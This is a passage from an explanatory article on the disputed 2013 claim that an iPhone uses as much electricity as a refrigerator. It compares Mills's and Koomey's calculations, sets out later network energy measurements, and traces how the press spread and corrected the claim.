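He also offered a "sanity check", dividing 1,000 TWh for the world's ICT by nearly three billion Internet-connected devices to get about 330 kWh per device. But this average includes desktop computers, which use far more electricity than phones, and data centers and wired networks that serve every kind of device. Mills acknowledged that some devices use much less than the average. Douglas put mobile data at less than 10% of ICT's energy use, which would be at most 100 TWh, or about 83 kWh for each of the 1.2 billion mobile data subscribers.

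### Testing Koomey's result

Koomey wrote that Mills was too high by a factor of 18, and in a short summary on his website he wrote "at least" 18. The factor compares his 61 kWh with two refrigerators at 550 kWh each. Mills's estimate for the phone was 700 kWh, which is 11.5 times Koomey's. The factor of 18 fairly measures the error in the sentence about two new refrigerators, but not how much Mills overestimated a phone's electricity use. More than four-fifths of Koomey's 61 kWh is an allowance for making the phone, for which he halved Mills's unsourced number.

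Koomey's result depends on his doubtful assumption that almost all the phones in the survey used 4G. PhoneArena noted in its account of the survey that the vast majority of Sprint's customers were still on 3G. The iPhone 5, the first iPhone that could use the new 4G networks, went on sale only in September 2012, the month of the iPhone figures. Koomey may therefore have made a milder version of the mistake he found in Luke's work. At the Swedish 3G intensity, delivering 12 GB would take 35 kWh, and his other steps would bring the total to about 102 kWh. His conclusion still holds, because that is less than a fifth of what an average new refrigerator uses.

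Keeping Mills's assumptions about the viewer changes the result more. Delivering the full 146 GB at 0.6 kWh/GB takes 87 kWh, and Koomey's other steps bring the total to about 181 kWh, roughly half of what Mills's refrigerator uses. At the 3G intensity, the network alone uses 422 kWh and the total is about 683 kWh, very close to Mills's 700. His number was therefore possible for someone who streamed video at Netflix's best quality over 3G every week. But that stream needs a steady 6 megabits a second, and Koomey described large downloads over 3G as painfully slow.

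Mills was prepared to accept a smaller number, saying in Marketplace's *No, your phone doesn’t use as much electricity as a refrigerator* (2013) that even a tenth of a refrigerator's electricity use would be "a big number". Koomey's figure of 61 kWh is about a tenth of what an average new refrigerator uses.

### Later measurements

Mobile networks now use far less electricity per gigabyte than in any of the 2013 calculations. *To what extent can current French mobile network support agricultural robots?* (2025) gives 0.224 kWh/GB for France in 2022, based on operators' reported electricity use and traffic. *First study on the energy consumption of communications networks*, by the Finnish communications regulator Traficom, gives 0.12 kWh/GB for Finland. *Assessing the Carbon Footprint of Virtual Meetings* (2026) dates the Finnish figure to 2022 and lists 0.26 kWh/GB for Belgium's 4G network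 in 2020. The Finnish figure is the least certain, because Traficom has since discontinued the statistic, saying that operators' data were not reliable or comparable enough.

At these intensities, the network would use 17–38 kWh a year to deliver Mills's weekly hour of high-definition video, instead of 300 kWh. The Melbourne researchers had projected 0.16–0.30 kWh/GB for new 4G equipment in 2015. Whole networks, which included older equipment, reached about that level five to seven years later.

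None of this directly shows how much energy networks used in 2013, but it allows a rough estimate. Analysys Mason (2026), a telecoms consultancy, found that operators' energy use per unit of traffic fell by 44% between 2021 and 2024, or about 18% a year. If the French and Finnish networks had improved at that pace since 2013, they would have started at 0.7–1.3 kWh/GB. At the 26% a year that Mills and the Melbourne researchers used, the range would be 1.8–3.4 kWh/GB. By this estimate, Mills's 2 is possible, and Koomey's 0.6 looks low for a whole network, though not for its 4G part. Luke's 19 is far above both ranges.

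Recent work also complicates Koomey's rule that each generation has its own intensity, since how busy a network is can matter as much as its generation. According to *Waste Factor and Waste Figure* (2024), 5G is about four times as efficient as 4G per unit of data. But *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) analyzes an operator's data and finds a 5G network that carried too little traffic to be efficient. Switching off some of its 5G carriers and moving their traffic to 4G would save energy. Two sets of figures for 4G base stations alone, both in *Incentivising green video streaming through a 2-tier subscription model with carbon-aware rewards* (2026), differ by a factor of six.

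Mills's forecast about heavy users has come true in at least one country. People in Finland used an average of 75 GB each per month over mobile networks in the first half of 2025, according to Traficom, six times as much as Mills's heavy user. Finland is an extreme case, partly because many homes there use mobile broadband. At 0.12 kWh/GB, this traffic would use 108 kWh per person a year, about a third of what Mills calculated for one-sixth of the data.

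Traffic has grown faster than efficiency at some operators but not at others. Analysys Mason's *Operators are failing to reduce energy per PB of traffic fast enough* reports that T-Mobile USA cut its energy use per unit of traffic by 71% between 2021 and 2024. Its total energy use fell by 7% even though its traffic more than tripled. The Thai operator AIS cut its energy use per unit of traffic by 76%, but its traffic grew more than sixfold by 2025 and its total energy use rose by 32%.

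### Average allocation and marginal use

All these calculations share a limitation that Koomey acknowledged. He used average allocation, as he had for the Palm VII, but routers and switches draw nearly the same power whether they are idle or fully loaded. If one person stops watching video, the network uses almost as much electricity as before, so Koomey's 7.2 kWh is a share of a fixed total rather than an amount anyone could save.

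Mills wrote in his reply that a phone causes electricity to be used elsewhere, and compared the network to a city full of idling cars that rev up when one driver sets off. He was right that networks use electricity while idle, but mostly wrong that their use rises with traffic. Ericsson's *Operational electricity consumption of European telecom network operators nearly constant* (2025) reports that European operators' electricity use stayed stable from 2015 to 2018 while their traffic tripled.

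More data can still raise electricity use in the long run. CEET points out that operators build networks to handle the busiest hour, around nine in the evening. If many people watch video then, operators will need more equipment sooner. Neither Mills nor Koomey tried to estimate this effect. A simple calculation may not work, because in the study of French networks, multiplying added traffic by the average of 0.224 kWh/GB completely failed to reproduce the modeled increase in energy use.

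If a network's electricity use depends more on its coverage and number of customers than on its traffic, dividing it equally among connections makes at least as much sense as dividing it by traffic. A.T. Kearney's figure of 23.4 kWh per connection appears to have been calculated this way. Luke added it to his 361 kWh as a separate use, so he probably counted some of the same electricity twice. GSMA's benchmark for 2021, which *Energy-Aware 6G Network Design* (2025) cites, was 14.8 kWh per connection. Smartphone owners should be assigned more than an equal share, since operators built their faster networks largely for them. But Luke's 361 kWh would be right only if an iPhone accounted for about 15 times as much of the network's electricity as the average connection.

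## How the claim spread, and Koomey's criticism of the press

Most people who saw Mills's comparison in August 2013 read a different claim from the one in his report. Mills had based the comparison on watching an hour of video a week on a phone or tablet. Within days, news sites reported that the average iPhone used more electricity than a refrigerator, and they attributed Luke's figure of 361 kWh to Mills.

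The Breakthrough Institute published the iPhone comparison first. Its post opened with Luke's figures and gave Mills's claim about two refrigerators much further down. A careful reader could tell the two apart, but the opening attributed Luke's figures only to "recent data", and most of the post was about Mills's report.

On 14 August, Bryan Walsh of Time thanked the institute for noticing the report first and wrote that the average iPhone used 361 kWh "according to Mills' calculations". The same day, Carmel Lobello quoted Walsh in The Week's *Your iPhone uses more energy than a refrigerator* and attributed the figure to Mills's paper. Walsh had written that the iPhone "probably" used more than a refrigerator, but The Week left out "probably" in its headline and changed the average iPhone to "your iPhone". Lobello also changed Mills's 10% of the world's electricity to 10% of its energy, a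 much larger amount.

A small error suggests that the writers were copying. The Breakthrough post said the 361 kWh covered the phone's connections, data and charging. It covers only the data, and the total for all three is 388 kWh, as the post explained further down. Walsh and Lobello both repeated the error.

HuffPost's *Your iPhone Uses More Energy Than A Refrigerator?* quotes in full Mills's sentence about weekly video and two refrigerators, but then presents Luke's calculation as a clarification. Luke's figure of 388 kWh is only 1.2 times what the refrigerator in his comparison used, so it could not explain Mills's claim about two refrigerators.

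Mills is partly to blame for the confusion, since Luke told Walsh that Mills had confirmed the calculation. David Douglas later pointed out for the Breakthrough Institute that Luke and Mills had taken very different approaches. Mills may have been endorsing Luke's conclusion rather than the inputs behind it. In his September reply, also for the Institute, Mills complained that some in the media had "seized on" the comparison between an iPhone and a refrigerator, but he did not disown it or mention that the 361 kWh figure was Luke's.

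### The corrections

Walsh added a long update to the Time post, in which he credited the calculation to Luke, printed Luke's email, and explained that Luke had combined relatively heavy data use with a near-worst-case figure for electricity per gigabyte. Walsh acknowledged that the original post should have mentioned the wide range of estimates and that this one was at the "very high end". But the opening paragraph did not change, so the post still begins with the claims that the iPhone probably uses more and that the 361 kWh figure is Mills's.

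The update also quoted two computer scientists who had spoken to MSN News, which rated the iPhone claim "false". Gernot Heiser of the University of New South Wales called Mills's work "blatantly wrong", and Gang Zhou of the College of William and Mary thought the figures were at least ten times too high. The comments Walsh quoted were about the power phones use, while most of the electricity in the comparison was for networks. Heiser also said he would still have to look at how Mills had reached his figure.

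On 19 August, Elmer-DeWitt (2013) wrote in the Fortune article *Does an iPhone really burn more coal than a refrigerator?* that charging an iPhone 5 cost 41 cents a year and that Apple ran its data centers entirely on renewable energy. Neither fact rebuts Mills's claim, because he had himself said that charging was negligible and his original phone calculation left out data centers. Elmer-DeWitt also credited Walsh's update with showing that Mills exaggerates because he thinks burning coal is a good thing, but the current version of Walsh's post contains no such remark.

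The public radio program Marketplace was the most direct. The headline of its 23 August story began with "No", and Adriene Hill interviewed both men. Mills stood by his numbers but also argued that even a tenth of a refrigerator's electricity would be a lot, and he said the debate made for "an interesting conversation". Hill gave Koomey's figure of about 60 kWh and Mills's of about 700 kWh but did not explain why they differed.

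Hill also asked why such claims catch on. Bruce Nordman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that nobody would care about a one-headed cat around the corner, but everyone would want to see a three-headed one, whether or not it existed. Nordman had worked with Koomey on the 1999 memo and the Palm VII study, so he was not a neutral observer. In *Story on NPR's Marketplace about the fridge vs. iPhone comparison*, Koomey called Nordman a friend and said he wished he had thought of the analogy.

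Jonah Berger, a marketing professor at the Wharton School who had written a book on why things catch on, said people share a fact like this because it is amazing, makes them look smart, and gives them something new to add to a conversation about the environment that everyone is already having. Berger thought the controversy helped the claim stick.

### Koomey's earlier advice on numbers

Koomey had been writing about the press and energy statistics for more than a decade. In the magazine of the National Association of Science Writers (NASW, 2002), he traced this work to the argument over how much electricity computers use. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) examined that argument and three other cases of misleading energy figures.

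One of the cases began in 1989, when Jane Thornton, a co-author of the article, roughly estimated that poor power quality cost American manufacturers $13–26 billion a year. Others dropped her caveats and applied the number to the whole economy, and an industry research institute later based an estimate of $50 billion on it.

Koomey and his co-authors recommended checking a number in three steps:

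1. Define the terms and decide what the number should cover.
2. Examine the data, including the source's credibility and possible bias, and compare the number with independent evidence.
3. Ask whether the conclusion follows from the data.

They advised readers to go back to the original source and try to reproduce the figure with simple arithmetic. They wrote that if a number has no documentation, its source is suspect. They asked researchers to describe their results precisely to reporters and to refute errors as they appear. In *Sorry, wrong number*, a two-page version for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Koomey (2003) warned readers not to accept figures as facts just because they are in print.

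The 2002 article also has the best evidence of how the press handled Mills's first claims. Koomey and colleagues found six news stories, three magazine editorials and five investment bank reports that repeated the *Forbes* numbers with little or no sign of the dispute. About 20 other stories mentioned the dispute, and most of those gave the impression that experts disagreed. Two publications credited numbers like Mills's to the Energy Information Administration, much as *Time* would later credit Luke's figure to Mills. *USA Today* corrected one of its stories two months later, replacing 13% with the Berkeley laboratory's figure of about 3%. *Newsweek* was still printing 15% in May 2002.

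### The 2014 article

In January 2014, Koomey (2014) published *Separating Fact From Fiction* in *IEEE Consumer Electronics Magazine*. He gave four reasons why the media keep repeating false technical claims:

- **Newness.** News organizations want the latest information quickly. Inventing a striking number takes far less time than refuting it, and by the time a refutation is ready the subject is old news.
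- **Profit.** Publishers have cut the specialists who could check such claims. They also need large audiences and depend on advertisers, some of whom benefit from leaving things as they are.
- **The appeal of contrarians.** Journalists like the story of an environmentalist who turns skeptic, and they treat the conversion as a sign of credibility.
- **False balance.** Reporters find it safest to quote two sides, even when one of them is wrong.

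He also proposed four remedies. News organizations should not report a technical claim unless the reporter and editor understand the subject and have talked to the relevant experts. Journalists should accept that many technical questions have right and wrong answers. People with the means should experiment with ways to fund journalism without the profit motive. And the profession needs more journalists with technical training.

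Koomey was careless with the claim himself. He wrote that, according to the coal-funded study, an iPhone uses as much electricity as two refrigerators. This combined the iPhone from Luke's comparison with the two refrigerators from Mills's. He also listed MSN News and the Huffington Post among the outlets that had discussed the report, without mentioning that MSN had rated the claim false.

### How well the four causes fit

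The claim spread partly because it was new and Koomey had not yet responded. Time and The Week both ran it on the same day, five days before his first reply. He and his colleagues had taken four years to publish their journal article on the Palm VII claim. But by 2013 that article had been in print for nine years, and a reporter who looked up Mills's earlier work could have found it.

The headlines fit Koomey's point about the pressure to attract readers, but his evidence for the rest of the profit argument is weaker. He gave no figures on staff cuts, and nothing in the coverage suggests that advertisers influenced it. The Breakthrough Institute, which started the iPhone version of the claim, is a think tank, not a news company. Marketplace's public radio story rejecting the claim supports his case for other ways of funding journalism, but MSN News, a commercial site, rejected it too.

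The contrarian explanation fits worst, because Mills was not an environmentalist who had changed his mind, and the early stories introduced him as the head of a technology and investment advisory firm. The Breakthrough post made his findings more credible by noting that they agreed with Greenpeace's.

Time and The Week initially quoted no critics, so false balance cannot explain how the claim first spread. It better describes the next stage, when HuffPost ran a headline saying the research "Spurs Debate" and presented Mills's denials beside Koomey's criticism without working out who was right. Koomey praised Marketplace for avoiding this mistake.

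The 2002 article has stronger evidence of false balance, from 35 news stories about how much oil lay under the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Advocates on both sides drew on the same government study, and reporters mostly quoted the numbers those advocates had picked from it. Few if any quoted the geologists. The most common figure, 16 billion barrels, appeared in 24 of the stories. The study's average estimate of the oil worth extracting from the disputed area at $20 a barrel was 3.2 billion barrels.

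The main failure in August 2013 was that writers copied a number without tracing it to its source. The 2002 article had clearly described this problem, including how news organizations reprint press releases with little checking, but the four causes listed in 2014 do not include it. The 2002 article's advice to return to the original source would also have been easier to follow than Koomey's later remedies. Anyone who opened Mills's report would have found 700 kWh in his footnote rather than 361.

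Koomey's four causes all concern newsrooms, while Berger's explanation also covers readers, who pass surprising facts along for their own reasons and would do so even if every reporter had technical training. It also explains why the simpler version of the claim won, since "your iPhone" is easier to repeat than an hour of weekly video on a phone or tablet. If Berger is right that controversy helps such claims stick, Koomey's rebuttals may have helped this one last a little longer. But neither man had measured why people shared it.

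### Should Mills's record have disqualified him?

Koomey thought the bigger question was why the press paid any attention to Mills. In his post of 19 August, Koomey wrote that Mills had made so many incorrect claims that nobody should treat him as a serious participant in discussions of computers' electricity use. In 2014, Koomey compared the press with science, where people who keep repeating refuted claims without new evidence lose their standing.

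This advice is reasonable for a reporter on a deadline, who has no time to model a mobile network but can check whether a source has been badly wrong before. Mills had made almost the same comparison in 2000, never documented it, and was wrong by a factor of about 2,000.

But that error did not prove the new claim false. A Palm VII transferred about a megabyte of data a year, while the viewer in Mills's 2013 calculation transferred 146 gigabytes. According to HuffPost, when MSN asked Koomey about the new report, he answered with the Palm VII result, which he and his colleagues had expressly limited to the year 2000. He needed a new calculation to show that Mills was wrong again, and he soon produced one.

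A ban on Mills would also have kept out the better parts of his report, including a reasonable figure for the electricity that mobile networks used per gigabyte. It might not have stopped the iPhone claim, since the 361 kWh came from Luke, who had no such record. Mills's history was a good reason to check his numbers before printing them, and to leave them out if nobody could. Koomey's own 2002 method treats a source's credibility as one check among several.

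Koomey has been gentler with others who overestimate the Internet's energy use. In 2021, he and Eric Masanet published a commentary in the journal *Joule* on common errors in such estimates. According to Deccan Herald's *The internet eats up less energy than you might think*, they said that exaggerated claims often come from well-intentioned researchers who do not know how quickly the technology changes. UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* lists the four errors they described: oversimplifying, assuming that energy use rises in step with data traffic, projecting too far ahead, and generalizing from one part of the system to the whole. Masanet admitted that he and Koomey had made such errors.

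Koomey now applies the same warnings to data centers. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026) summarizes a guide for electricity regulators that he wrote with the energy group GridLab. The guide advises analysts to check "amazing factoids" independently before repeating them. It also warns that developers may be inflating or duplicating their requests for grid connections, which would overstate future demand.

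In August 2026, Koomey told a manufacturers' conference in Ohio that explosive growth in electricity demand is a local phenomenon "fanned by media attention". His figures, in a series of blog posts headed *MIT processor database just released* (2026), support him on the national total. They show that US electricity use did not grow from 2018 to 2023, then rose by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. But data centers' share of US electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023, according to his guide for regulators, so reporters had good reason to cover them.

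### Who paid whom

The claim spread even though Mills had disclosed his coal-industry sponsors. Time, The Week, HuffPost and Marketplace all mentioned the sponsorship, though The Week did so only near the end. Mills told MSN that he had not written the report to promote coal.

Koomey, by contrast, has had clients with reason to welcome low estimates of how much electricity their products use. A partial, undated client list on his website includes AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Samsung and Sony. It also includes the Rocky Mountain Institute, where Amory Lovins worked when he challenged Mills in 1999. In the first paragraph of his 2014 article, Koomey calls Mills's study coal-funded. The article's author note gives his Stanford position and his books, and the client list appears separately at the foot of the page.

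Koomey discloses funding more prominently in his recent work. The chipmaker NVIDIA paid for the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), which he co-wrote, and the acknowledgements list his other funding from AMD, Amazon, Cadence and Microsoft. Amazon Web Services funded his 2026 study of water use at data centers, which found that among the companies that reported this measure, Amazon used the least water on site per unit of computing electricity. Koomey and his co-author relied on the companies' own figures and wrote that they had kept full editorial independence.

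These interests are a reason to check both men's assumptions. Mills's doubtful choices in the phone calculation mostly raised his total, which his sponsors might have wanted. Koomey's choices went in both directions. His figure for electricity per gigabyte was probably too low for networks as a whole, which lowered his total, but he raised it by allowing more for manufacturing the phone than he thought was justified.
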